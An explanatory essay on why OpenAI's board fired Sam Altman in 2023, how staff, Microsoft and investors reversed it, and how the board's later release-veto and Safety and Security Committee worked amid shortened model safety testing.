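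Those failings matter a great deal to whether the directors treated Altman fairly, but less to why they acted, because people act on what they believe, whether or not they have checked it. Sutskever also had reasons to soften his account by the time he testified, since he still had a financial interest in OpenAI and thought the company was probably paying his lawyers. Yet at trial in May 2026 he confirmed that he had written the memo and had described a pattern of lying, Fortune (2026) reported.

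Most or all of his screenshots came from Murati, who had also told directors about her doubts about Altman herself. In her recorded testimony, she said Altman had undermined her and set executives against each other. She also said she had checked with Kwon in the legal department about GPT-4 Turbo and found that his account and Altman's were "not the same thing", according to Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati testifies under oath* (2026). Shopifreaks, an online retail site, is a minor source, but the quotation is consistent with her other testimony.

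Although Murati supplied much of the evidence against Altman, Khaleej Times reported that she wanted him to remain chief executive and pressed the directors for a fuller justification after they fired him. She was also in charge of OpenAI's products, so she was unlikely to side with anyone who wanted to slow the company down.

Toner gave her reasons in a video deposition shown to the jury. She said there was "no one single cause". According to the Business Insider account that Slashdot quotes, she listed concerns about Altman's honesty and candour, his resistance to oversight, complaints from "his inner management team" and "his manipulation of board processes", but not the pace of releases.

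### Toner's paper and the fight over her seat

In October 2023 Toner and several co-authors published *Decoding Intentions*, a paper about how governments and AI companies can convince others that they mean what they say. It recommends "costly signals", which are promises or actions that make the sender lose something if it fails to follow through. A company that keeps a finished product off the market, for example, gives up customers and publicity, so outsiders have more reason to believe it cares about safety than if it merely said so.

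The paper applied this idea to OpenAI and its closest rival, Anthropic. It treated GPT-4's long safety document as a serious signal, but argued that the earlier launch of ChatGPT had overshadowed it and pushed competitors to hurry their own safety reviews. Anthropic had held back its chatbot, Claude, until another company released something similar, and the paper praised the delay as a sign of restraint, according to The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle*.

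One director had criticised the effects of ChatGPT's release in print and praised a competitor for delaying its own release. None of the four directors who voted to remove Altman published anything closer to a complaint about OpenAI's pace before the vote.

According to Futurism, Altman reprimanded Toner in an email that the New York Times saw. He said the paper put OpenAI at risk while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company over a data breach. He had a point, because a regulator could quote a sitting director's criticism against the company. But OpenAI's directors owed their duty to the public mission, and a director might reasonably think that honest research on AI races served it.

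Sutskever sided with Altman at first. He found Toner's article strange and thought publishing it was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director. He discussed with Altman whether she should leave the board and, at least at one point, supported the idea. Within weeks he voted with her to fire Altman, but it is very unlikely that he did so because he agreed with her about ChatGPT.

The problem was that, by Toner's account, Altman then lied to other directors to get her off the board. *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*, an account of the trial, reports that he lied to another board member about McCauley's intentions towards Toner. If so, the directors could easily expose the lie by asking McCauley.

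Toner has called the paper's role "way overplayed." She said the dispute came in late October, when the directors were "already talking pretty seriously" about firing Altman. The timing supports her, because Sutskever had been thinking about it for a year. The dispute probably still made the vote more urgent. If Altman had replaced Toner with an ally, the three remaining critics would have been half of a six-member board and could not have outvoted the rest.

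### What the directors thought they could not see

Toner gave her fullest public account in a May 2024 podcast, and *Helen Toner (ex-OpenAI board member)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reproduces the main passage. She said Altman had given the board inaccurate information "on multiple occasions" about the company's few formal safety processes, so the directors could not tell how well those processes were working or what needed to change.

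She also complained that Altman had not told the board he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, a $175 million investment fund, while presenting himself as a director with no financial interest in the company. Altman said he did not benefit from the fund. The complaint concerns whether the directors could trust him, not how quickly OpenAI released models.

In similar testimony, reported by Piedmont Exedra, McCauley described "buckets of concerns" about complaints from senior staff, resistance to oversight and lies, and "repeated crisis events" that Altman's behaviour had caused. The board was also hearing that others at the company had begun to copy his dishonesty.

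McCauley went further than Toner in explaining why this could not wait. She described growing doubts about whether the board was really overseeing the for-profit business at a time when the stakes for AI safety "were going to get a lot higher." A director who might tolerate a vague report about a chatbot that writes poems would have much less reason to tolerate one about a system that could help someone build a weapon. By the time such a system arrived, it might be too late to start demanding better reports.

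The strongest link between the firing and safety is McCauley's worry about models that OpenAI had yet to build. She wanted the board to be told the truth about them. She could have had this worry without thinking that OpenAI had released any existing model too early.

### The WilmerHale review

After Altman's return, a special committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. The firm interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. When OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024, it also announced that Altman would rejoin the board.

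WilmerHale found that the board fired Altman because of a breakdown of trust, not because of worries about product safety, security or "the pace of development", or because of the company's finances or its statements to investors, customers or partners. It concluded that the directors' public statement had accurately given their reasons. It also found that they had acted in a hurry, without a full inquiry and without letting Altman respond.

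The firm said the board had acted within its "broad discretion" but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal." This means the directors were free either to fire him or to keep him. Fortune's *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (2024) overstated the finding by taking it to mean that the board should not have fired him.

OpenAI never published the full report, so outsiders cannot see which documents support the finding about pace. The company also had an interest in that finding, since it would rather tell customers that its leaders had fallen out than that its directors had found its products unsafe. Toner had no such interest, as she had lost her seat and was still accusing Altman of lying. Yet she also wrote that the directors "were not motivated by a desire to slow down OpenAI's work" (quoted in Robison, 2023, *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced*). The finding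 is probably true, since both sides of a bitter dispute agree on it.

Accounts of the firing agree less about safety. *OpenAI Has Full Confidence in CEO Sam Altman After Investigation* (Techlife News, 2024) quotes Toner and McCauley's joint response to the review, which said that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable". They said they had told the investigators the same thing. If some of that deception was about safety reviews, it seems odd to say that safety had nothing to do with the firing.

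The two accounts can both be true. WilmerHale ruled out concern about the safety of the products, whereas Toner's complaint was that Altman gave the board false information about the company's safety processes. A board could fire a chief executive for misleading it about safety checks even if it had no concerns about the products themselves.

### Firing him for secrecy or for speed

Directors who cared about candour would have acted differently from directors who wanted slower releases if the facts had been different. If Altman had released every model on the same date but told the board the truth about each one, directors who cared about candour would have had little reason to fire him, while those who wanted slower releases would have had as much reason as before. If he had delayed every model by six months but kept misleading the board, the directors who cared about candour would still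 have wanted him gone.

The directors' complaints were much more about Altman's honesty with the board than about the pace of releases. The Startup Fund and the campaign against Toner had no bearing on release dates. Even the complaints about products were about what the board had or hadn't been told. Zilis testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" that nobody had told it about ChatGPT's launch. The directors also objected that Altman had overstated which GPT-4 features had passed review. None of the four who fired him has named a release that they wanted the company to postpone.

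The popular belief still has some support. Toner clearly admired Anthropic's willingness to wait, and in 2024 she and McCauley wrote that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". Either may have hoped that a more open chief executive would also be more careful. But the vote needed all four directors, and Sutskever's account of his motives is almost entirely about dishonesty and bad management. D'Angelo's motives are the least clear, since he has said little in public.

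The board therefore very likely fired Altman for withholding and misreporting information it needed, and probably not for releasing models too fast. The directors presumably wanted honest safety reports so that they could object to a release if necessary. In that sense, the firing was an attempt to make later restraint possible, but it did not itself slow OpenAI down. That would have required an order to delay or cancel something, and nobody has described the directors giving one in the few days before they agreed to take Altman back.

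## How staff, Microsoft and investors reversed the firing

The board fired Altman on Friday, 17 November 2023, and agreed late the following Tuesday to take him back. No court overruled the directors in those five days, and nobody outside the board could vote them out. But OpenAI depended on things the directors did not control: about 770 employees, Microsoft's computers, investors' money, and the trust of its customers and partners.

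### A firing without an explanation

The directors lost people's trust first. Windows Central's *It was sort of amateur city* reports that they gave Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, no warning, and that he learned of the firing only after someone pulled him out of a meeting. Nadella testified in May 2026 that a director should have contacted him beforehand because Microsoft was OpenAI's "largest investor and strategic partner". After the firing, he asked board members for specifics but could not get clear answers, Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud* reports. He guessed that "jealousies" had played a part.

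Nadella was defending Microsoft against Musk's lawsuit, so it suited him to make the board look foolish. But OpenAI's own executives had the same complaint. In Hagey's account, summarised in *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Murati and other executives threatened to quit unless the directors explained the firing or resigned within 30 minutes. The directors were reluctant to give their reasons. This may have been partly because much of their evidence came from Murati, whom they had just made interim chief executive, and a full answer could have revealed her as a source.

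Sutskever has since admitted that the board acted hastily and lacked experience. He also told the court in 2026 that his colleagues had accepted "legal advice that wasn't very good", according to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he said he had not expected employees "to feel strongly either way" about Altman's removal. Directors who expected indifference would have seen little need to prepare to justify the firing to staff.

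The board could not rely on its replacement chief executive, Emmett Shear, to defend the firing either. When he took the job, he promised to investigate the process behind it, which he said had "seriously damaged our trust", PYMNTS reported.

### Microsoft's computers and a second company

By Saturday, Nadella had Microsoft's lawyers preparing documents for a new company for Altman's team, according to California Insider's *Microsoft CEO testifies in Oakland trial, defends partnership with OpenAI*. He testified that "we wanted to hang on to the band" and that he did not want the team to start its own company or recruiters to hire away OpenAI's employees one by one.

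Altman's team could use Microsoft's computers, whereas most people who leave an AI company to start another must first raise money for their own. Microsoft also had rights to OpenAI's technology. Nadella said in a remark that Musk's lawyers later used in court: "We have the data, IP rights, and all the capability." He added that Microsoft was "below them, above them, around them".

Nadella testified that he had been trying to reassure customers that their services would continue, which is plausible because customers were nervous. But if Microsoft could carry on without OpenAI, the directors could not stop the research by keeping control of OpenAI.

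Nadella denied demanding Altman's reinstatement and said he had been trying to stabilise OpenAI while preparing to hire its staff if necessary (Wang, 2026, *Musk v. Altman live updates*). Marc Toberoff, one of Musk's lawyers, called Nadella "instrumental" in Altman's return. These descriptions largely fit together, because Nadella's offer to hire Altman's team made it much harder for the board to hold out, even without a demand or a threat to cut off OpenAI's computing.

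### The approach to Anthropic

The proposed merger with Anthropic also briefly gave the directors an alternative to Altman. Toner told the other directors about it on a call on Saturday or Sunday, and they then spoke to Anthropic's leaders, including Dario and Daniela Amodei. Sutskever recalled that Anthropic's side was excited about the idea, but he did not know what the practical obstacles were.

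After Sutskever's testimony became public, Toner disputed on social media that she had suggested the merger, according to Marketing AI Institute. Sutskever had not testified that she had, since he did not know which side made the first approach.

A merger would have given the board an experienced chief executive and a second group of researchers who could build advanced models, which might have reduced the damage if many of OpenAI's own researchers left. But it would not have persuaded them to stay, and Microsoft would have kept its computers and its rights to OpenAI's technology. Marketing AI Institute thought the obstacles probably lay in the two companies' complicated agreements with investors. If so, the board could not pursue the merger, its best alternative to reinstating Altman, without the consent of investors who mostly wanted him back.

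### The staff letter

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) reported that Altman visited OpenAI's offices for talks on Sunday and posted a photograph of himself wearing a guest pass for what he said was the "first and last time". The board refused to reinstate him that night and replaced Murati with Shear, OpenAI's third chief executive in three days. Microsoft then announced that Altman and Brockman would join it to lead a new AI research team.

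On Monday, OpenAI's employees sent the board a letter threatening to move to Microsoft "imminently" unless all the directors resigned, appointed two new lead independent directors and reinstated Altman and Brockman. They suggested Bret Taylor, a former Salesforce executive, and Will Hurd, a former congressman and former OpenAI director, for the two seats. Microsoft had assured them it had positions for everyone, according to the letter's text in Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves*.

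Early reports counted just over 500 signatures. By the end of the day, 747 of 770 employees (97 percent) had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). On Tuesday Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, publicly promised any OpenAI employee who needed it a role "that matches your compensation", according to The Hill's *Microsoft offering to match compensation for OpenAI employees threatening to resign*. The offer meant employees could threaten to quit without much fear of losing their salaries.

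The employees complained mainly about how the board had acted. They wrote that the directors had never given written evidence for their allegations, despite many requests, and had replaced Murati "against the best interests of the company", according to InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter*. In the passages that Neowin and InformationWeek quote, the employees did not ask for faster releases or object to safety reviews.

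Even Murati signed. She later testified that OpenAI had been at "catastrophic risk of falling apart", Khaleej Times reported.

Rosie Campbell, the former safety researcher, supported Altman's return only because she feared that OpenAI might otherwise collapse and be absorbed into Microsoft. She saw his return as "the best way for OpenAI to not disintegrate", according to the Business Insider account that Slashdot quotes. Employees were threatening to move to Microsoft, and a safety researcher could support that threat in the hope that nobody would have to carry it out.

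Sutskever also signed on Monday. The Irish Times reported that he had come under increasing pressure from staff over the weekend. He wrote that he "deeply" regretted his part in the firing (Hetzner and Ivanova, 2023, *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman*). In 2026, he testified that he had signed to try to save the company from destruction (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). His stake in OpenAI was worth about $7 billion by the time he testified, but he said in his deposition that he had not been concerned about losing his shares the weekend before he signed.

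After Sutskever changed his mind, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner still held three of the board's four seats and could have outvoted him.

Some employees may also have signed because of pressure from colleagues or from Altman's side. McCauley testified that directors had heard reports of Altman and Brockman calling employees to say there had been "an evil coup", Piedmont Exedra reported. She was repeating what others had told the board, so this is weak evidence about what Altman or Brockman said. Still, 97 percent is suspiciously high for a petition, and the signers probably included some who were angry, some who were frightened and some who did not want to stay behind if their colleagues left.

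### Investors and the share sale

The employees also had a lot of money at stake. Before the firing, the investment firm Thrive Capital was leading a purchase of employees' shares that would value OpenAI at about $86 billion. The deal was in its final stages and could have closed in December, but the firing put it in doubt, according to Clark, Holmes and Victor, in *OpenAI’s $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing*.

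Heeter and Clark reported in *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns* that the investors were planning to buy up to $1 billion of stock, and possibly more, from employees and other shareholders. If OpenAI's 770 employees had sold the whole billion equally, each would have received about $1.3 million. The real amounts would have varied widely because some people held far more stock than others, but many employees must have had an unusually strong financial reason to want the crisis over by Christmas.

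The money from the share sale was going to shareholders, not to OpenAI. Cancelling the sale would not have reduced OpenAI's cash, but it would have angered the people the company most needed to keep. The board could not offer to buy their shares instead because it did not have a billion dollars.

Investors were also exploring legal action. One person at a venture fund told reporters that it "could come as soon as tomorrow" but did not say what form it would take. OpenAI's investors had agreed in writing that the mission came before their returns, which would have made any such claim difficult. Thrive meanwhile led the other investors in trying to arrange Altman's return, which looked more promising than a lawsuit.

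OpenAI could have lost staff and customers even if Microsoft had hired nobody. The AI companies Anthropic and Cohere saw more interest from OpenAI customers who wanted a second supplier. Salesforce's chief executive offered to match the salaries of OpenAI researchers who joined his company, and the founder of the startup Inflection invited them to "come run with us".

### The board's choice

On Monday evening, the three remaining directors were still prepared to find out whether employees would really quit, according to The Irish Times. They had some reason to take that risk, since signing a letter is much easier than leaving a job, and most of the signers presumably wanted to stay at OpenAI under Altman rather than join Microsoft.

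The case for holding out depended on how many employees the directors expected to stay and how good a settlement they could get. Suppose they valued control of a working OpenAI at 100 points, control of an empty one at zero, and a settlement in which most of them lost their seats at 40. They should then have held out only if they thought the chance that the staff would stay was above 40 percent.

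Microsoft's offer reduced that chance. Without the offer, a director might have put it at 70 percent, because hundreds of people cannot easily find good jobs together in a week. If the offer cut the chance to 10 percent, holding out would be worth 10 points, much less than the settlement.

Zero may also be too high a value for an empty OpenAI. If the staff had moved, they could have continued similar research at Microsoft, whose directors answered to shareholders and had no duty to OpenAI's mission. The nonprofit board would have kept its legal authority but had almost nobody left to supervise. If the directors thought this outcome was harmful and gave it minus 50 points, they would have needed more than a 60 percent chance that the staff would stay.

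The directors could still ask for conditions in return for giving way, because a mass departure would have hurt the other side too. Employees would have put their OpenAI shares at risk, and investors could have lost most of their investment. According to The American Bazaar, Nadella feared that employees would leave "en masse", which he said would have been bad for both companies.

### Could letting OpenAI collapse have served the mission?

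During the crisis, executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner replied that destroying the company could be consistent with the mission. Sutskever, who was at the meeting, remembered her saying this more directly. The employees quoted the remark in their letter as evidence that the board was unfit to run the company.

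Toner made a similar argument to the Wall Street Journal after she left the board. She said an OpenAI lawyer had told her the firing might bring down the company and that she would breach her fiduciary duties unless she resigned immediately. She called this an intimidation tactic and maintained that even OpenAI's destruction might "align with the mission", Robison reported.

In principle, she had a strong case. The company is only one way of pursuing the charity's mission. If the directors believed that the company had become dangerous and that they could no longer supervise it, closing it might have done more for the mission than keeping it open. OpenAI had accepted a similar idea in its Charter, where it promised to stop competing with a safer rival in some circumstances.

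The lawyer's argument, as Toner reported it, therefore seems too simple. The company's possible collapse did not automatically oblige the directors to resign. But because OpenAI's business was by far the charity's most valuable asset, they would have needed good reasons to think that losing it would help the public.

Sutskever testified that he could imagine "hypothetical extreme circumstances" in which destroying OpenAI would serve its mission, but that in November 2023 he "definitely" did not think it would.

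The more damaging objection is that the company's collapse would not have ended its research. Altman and hundreds of employees could have resumed it at Microsoft, on computers that already ran OpenAI's models. The move would have delayed the work, perhaps by several months, and some researchers would have gone elsewhere. The interruption might have been much longer if the staff had scattered among a dozen employers, but Nadella had made his offer precisely to keep them together.

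Toner's argument would have been much stronger if the directors had thought the nonprofit's continued involvement made OpenAI more dangerous, for instance by giving it an undeserved reputation for safety. None of the four is on record as arguing this at the time, and none said publicly that they wanted the company to close. Toner said they had fired Altman to strengthen OpenAI, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to destroy it.

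### What happened to the products

OpenAI kept releasing products during the crisis. On Tuesday, while the directors were still negotiating, it began giving all ChatGPT users free access to a voice feature that let them speak to the chatbot and hear its replies, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI staff make jokes about CEO drama* (2023). Paying subscribers had had the feature since September, so extending it was probably not a difficult safety decision. But it shows that the product teams could carry on with a release while almost the entire staff was threatening to resign.

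The GPT Store, an online shop for customised versions of ChatGPT, did arrive late. OpenAI had announced on 6 November that the store would open later that month. On 30 November it told developers to expect it in early 2024 instead. "A few unexpected things have been keeping us busy!" it wrote in an email quoted in Bloomberg's *OpenAI delays launch of online store for custom chatbots* (2023). In the same email, OpenAI gave its earlier target as December rather than November, so the crisis may have caused only part of the delay. Reuters' *OpenAI delays launch of custom GPT store to early 2024* (2023) reported that OpenAI was also still improving the chatbots in response to customers' feedback.

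The board's decision to fire Altman probably helped cause this delay by disrupting the company, but that does not make the firing an act of restraint. No director is known to have asked OpenAI to hold back the store, and neither news report mentions engineers using the extra weeks to fix a safety problem.

The employees' share sale was also delayed, from late 2023 to February 2024, according to Gulf News. Shareholders had to wait and had some worry, but the delay did not keep any model from the public.

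### The settlement

Late on Tuesday, 21 November, the two sides announced a deal. It gave employees most of what they had demanded, but not everything.

| What employees demanded on Monday | What they got |
|---|---|
| Altman and Brockman return | Both returned to the company, but neither immediately regained his board seat |
| All four directors resign | Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left; D'Angelo stayed |
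| Two new lead independent directors, such as Taylor and Hurd | Taylor became chair, and the economist Larry Summers joined instead of Hurd |

The new board also agreed to an independent review of the firing, which the law firm WilmerHale conducted. The concessions gave the departing directors some hope that someone would investigate their complaints, and left one person on the board who knew what those complaints were. Altman formally returned as CEO on 29 November.

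Microsoft had no vote on the new directors, but Altman and others at OpenAI asked Nadella for his views. He and his colleagues discussed 14 candidates, WIRED reported. Nadella objected to Diane Greene, who had run Google's cloud business, and Bing Gordon, who had sat on Amazon's board, because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. One person he suggested, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, the former chief executive of the Gates Foundation, joined the board in March 2024, according to GeekWire.

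Nadella called his comments suggestions and said, correctly, that the board could have ignored them. Desmond-Hellmann was also well qualified to run a large charity. Still, Microsoft's commercial rivalries had no obvious bearing on who would best protect OpenAI's mission. It is unclear whether Greene or Gordon would have joined the board if Nadella had said nothing.

Altman wrote that he had "zero ill will" toward Sutskever and hoped they could continue to work together, according to Futurism's *Et Tu, Ilya?*. Sutskever never returned to the board and left OpenAI in May 2024. Toner and McCauley, the two independent directors who had spoken most about the safety of future models, also left the board. Campbell, who had wanted Altman back to hold the company together, testified that she worried their replacements did not have "the same kind of safety experience".

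## The board's veto over releases, 2023 to 2025

When the new directors took over, the board's clearest power was to dismiss the chief executive. Less than three weeks after Altman formally returned, OpenAI published a policy that let them overrule him on an individual release without dismissing him.

### A written power to overrule

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, dated 18 December 2023, dealt with catastrophic risks, which OpenAI defined as those that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage or kill or severely harm many people. Staff would score each model, both without and with safeguards, as low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and the model's ability to act on its own. OpenAI could release a model only if its score with safeguards was medium or lower, and could keep developing it only if that score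 was high or lower.

By default, the chief executive or someone he chose made every decision, but the board could "reverse a decision and/or mandate a revised course of action." Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says Board Can Overrule CEO on Safety of New AI Releases* (2023) pointed out that directors could therefore hold back a model even if management thought it was safe.

The veto added little legally, because the directors could already give orders to the subsidiary. The bigger change was that they would get more information. OpenAI's Preparedness team, which ran the tests, would send them a monthly report. They would also receive documents on safety decisions "without needing to proactively ask", and could request an outside audit of the test results. A year earlier, Toner had found out that two GPT-4 features lacked approval only because she asked for proof.

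However, the policy covered only catastrophic risks. ChatGPT, which transformed the industry in 2022, came nowhere near a catastrophic capability and would probably have passed every test. OpenAI also described pausing a model as a "last resort". In its two hypothetical examples of the process, one about persuasion and one about cyberattacks, management accepts its advisers' plan and the board does not overrule it. The examples suggest that OpenAI expected this outcome to be normal, though they don't prove how directors would behave.

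### The committee with Altman and without him

On 28 May 2024, the board formed a Safety and Security Committee (SSC) to advise it on safety decisions. Four directors led it: Taylor, D'Angelo, Altman and the lawyer Nicole Seligman (OpenAI, 2024). The other five members were senior employees, including the chief scientist and the heads of security and preparedness. Counting Altman, six of the nine members worked for the company. Paul Nakasone, a retired general, became the tenth member in June.

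This committee was a strange check on the chief executive because Altman, who made the final decision on releases by default, would have been helping to review his own choices. It could only make recommendations to the full board, and its first task was a 90-day review of OpenAI's safety processes.

When the review ended in September, OpenAI reorganized the committee. Altman, Taylor and the employees left it. Zico Kolter, who runs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair, with D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman as the other members. An OpenAI spokesperson later declined to tell Obsolete, a newsletter about the AI industry, why Altman had left the committee.

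In *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), OpenAI called the new SSC an independent oversight committee and said that it, along with the full board, would have the authority "to delay a release until safety concerns are addressed." Kolter's appointment mattered almost as much as the new wording, because outside directors had struggled to judge technical files and he was one who could read the test results as an expert.

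OpenAI named one release that the committee had already reviewed, the reasoning model o1. The committee had examined the criteria for judging whether o1 was fit to launch and the results of its safety tests. OpenAI had released a preview of o1 on 12 September, four days before it announced the committee's new form, so at least part of that review probably took place while Altman was still a member. OpenAI did not mention any condition the committee had set or any change to the launch date, and there is no sign that the directors used what they learned to slow the release.

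### How a release reaches the committee

OpenAI revised the Preparedness Framework in April 2025. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a new model goes through these steps:

1. Staff decide whether the policy covers the model. It covers every frontier model (one of the company's most advanced) that OpenAI plans to release, and smaller updates with unexpectedly large gains in ability. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a panel of senior employees, settles unclear cases.
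2. Staff run automated tests for dangerous abilities and send the SAG a Capabilities Report.
3. The SAG decides whether the model has crossed a threshold. It can also ask for a "deep dive", such as laboratory studies or attacks by human experts.
4. If the model has reached the High threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report on how they will prevent severe harm. The SAG can recommend release, ask for more evidence or call for stronger protections.
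5. The chief executive or a delegate makes the "go/no-go" decision and can do so without the SAG.
6. The SSC can review the decision and demand more information, and the board can reverse it.

The committee comes last in this process and its consent isn't required, so a model is released unless the directors intervene. They also aren't guaranteed any notice. If management approved a release on Wednesday for a Thursday launch, the directors would have a day to read the file, meet and reverse the decision, perhaps after journalists had been invited. A rule requiring the committee's signature for every major launch would instead make management wait for its approval.

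The committee also depends on the company for nearly all its information. Employees choose and run the tests, and company leaders brief the SSC on the results. Management appoints the SAG's members and its chair, and OpenAI did not name the members in the revised policy. According to Obsolete, a spokesperson said the chair, Sandhini Agarwal, was making "all of the evaluation calls" about which protections OpenAI needed. If the SAG decides at the first step that a model falls outside the policy, the directors may have nothing to review.

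OpenAI promised the committee regular contact with the safety and security teams, so a worried researcher could raise concerns without going through Altman. But a former employee told Obsolete that details of safety procedures were so "siloed" that the employee could never tell what OpenAI had promised or whether it had kept those promises. Directors who visit a few times a year would presumably find it even harder to tell.

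The committee would be less dependent if it had its own experts. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the AI policy group Encode and a frequent critic of OpenAI, was "cautiously optimistic" about Kolter, particularly if the committee could hire staff, according to *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025). Calvin thought the promises might matter a great deal or might prove to be only "words on paper".

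The steps have changed little since then. The committee has had legal backing from two state attorneys general since October 2025. In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate policy to comply with Californian and European law, which still refers readers to the 2025 steps for how OpenAI decides on releases. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that by August 2026 OpenAI was preparing another version of the Preparedness Framework.

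### One week for GPT-4o

GPT-4o, a model that could handle text, images and speech, was the first big test of the 2023 policy. OpenAI's leaders had set a launch date in May 2024, and staff squeezed the tests for catastrophic risks into a single week to meet it, according to a Washington Post investigation that the Sun Journal republished. "We basically failed at the process," one person told the Post. OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before the tests began.

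A member of the Preparedness team gave a more favourable account. He said a week was enough to complete the tests, although the timing had been "squeezed". The team had held rehearsals and arranged for human evaluators in several cities to start as soon as the model was ready, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. He had also agreed with Murati and other leaders in April that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested.

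The fallback was a sensible precaution, and it let managers respond to a bad result without cancelling the event. But it also meant that a bad result would probably have changed which model OpenAI launched, but not the launch date. Anyone who wanted more time for testing would have had to argue for it separately.

Lindsey Held, a spokesperson for OpenAI, denied that it had cut corners on safety, though she acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for staff. She said OpenAI had initially held back some multimedia features to continue its safety work, and would allow more time in future. Held credited the delay to those features to the company and did not mention the directors.

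Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on keeping advanced AI under human control, resigned within days of GPT-4o's launch. He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety*). His complaint was broader than GPT-4o, since he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities and thought they were devoting too little to preparing for AGI. OpenAI defended its safety practices, and Altman said he appreciated Leike's commitment (Silicon UK, *Former OpenAI Executive Raises Safety Concerns*). Leike's resignation is good evidence that a senior safety researcher had lost an internal argument, but weaker evidence that the model was unsafe.

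The 2023 policy had been in force for five months, and the directors had all the power they needed to intervene. They could have ordered another month of tests, for example. But they may have had very little information on which to base that decision. They received a regular safety report only once a month, so there was only about a one-in-four chance that one would arrive during the week of testing. Staff had warned even the SAG that it would have limited time to study the results.

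None of the Post's sources described a director asking for more time, or management asking the directors for approval. The testers expected GPT-4o to pass, so a fully informed board might well have let the launch go ahead. The board formed the SSC 15 days after the launch. The rushed tests or Leike's resignation may have prompted this, but OpenAI cited neither and said instead that it had begun training its next major model.

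### From months to days

Complaints continued after Held promised more time. In April 2025, eight people who worked at OpenAI or tested its models from outside told the Financial Times that they had "just days" for evaluations that would once have taken several months, according to *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* (2025). Some had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reported that one tester called this "reckless".

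Former employees also objected that OpenAI tested earlier versions of a model, known as checkpoints, and then released a later one. One called this "bad practice", Outsource Accelerator reported. A few extra days of training can change how a model behaves, though the difference won't matter in every case.

Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, replied that the company had "a good balance of how fast we move and how thorough we are." A spokesperson told Obsolete that it was not "very fair" to describe the testing as reduced. OpenAI gave a fuller defence in its revised Preparedness Framework, published the following week. It said it could now improve models often, sometimes without a major new training run, so it needed automated tests that could keep up. It said it would still use experts for slower investigations.

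Shorter testing is sometimes reasonable, since an automated test can find as much overnight as a team finds in a month, and a small update to a well-studied model does not need six months. But automation inside OpenAI would not fix the limits on outside testing. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's o3 before its release on 16 April. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* reports that METR did this "in a relatively short time" and with simple tools, and said that more effort would probably have drawn better performance out of the model. If testers underestimate what a model can do, the directors and everyone else who relies on their results will too.

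OpenAI (2025) reported in its safety document for o3 and a smaller model, o4-mini, that the SAG had found neither model reached a High threshold. This was the first release under the revised framework, which was one day old. Employees had presumably worked from drafts, but the directors must have had little experience applying the new rules.

Two days before releasing o3, OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 without a safety report. The company said GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" and did not need one. That was defensible, since the model was mainly better at coding and following instructions. Still, a similar question had come up in 2023, when executives disagreed over whether GPT-4 Turbo needed a review. In both cases, people inside the company decided how much scrutiny the model would get.

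By then the SSC had been independent for seven months. In a February 2025 update on its safety commitments, OpenAI (2025) said the committee oversaw major releases. The committee could have set a minimum testing period or required evaluators to confirm that they had had enough time. Neither step appears in any of the accounts of the shortened tests, and OpenAI did not cite the committee's approval in its replies. If the committee had insisted on longer tests, OpenAI would have had a good reason to mention it that week.

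### If a rival releases first

The April 2025 revision also allowed OpenAI to adjust its safeguards if another developer released a dangerous system without comparable ones. OpenAI would first have to confirm "rigorously" that this had happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

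The case for this clause rests on marginal risk, the extra danger that one more release adds. If anyone can already download a model that explains how to make a biological weapon, a terrorist gains little from OpenAI's version, and strict limits on it mostly inconvenience honest scientists. OpenAI had reasoned similarly about GPT-2 in 2019, when other groups were already building models like it.

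However, the clause ties OpenAI's minimum standard to its least careful competitor. If a rival releases a system with almost no protection, OpenAI could weaken its own protection greatly and still have more than the rival. The condition about overall risk is supposed to prevent that, but OpenAI itself judges whether that condition is met, at a time when it is probably losing customers. OpenAI must announce any adjustment, so outsiders should at least be able to see when it uses the clause.

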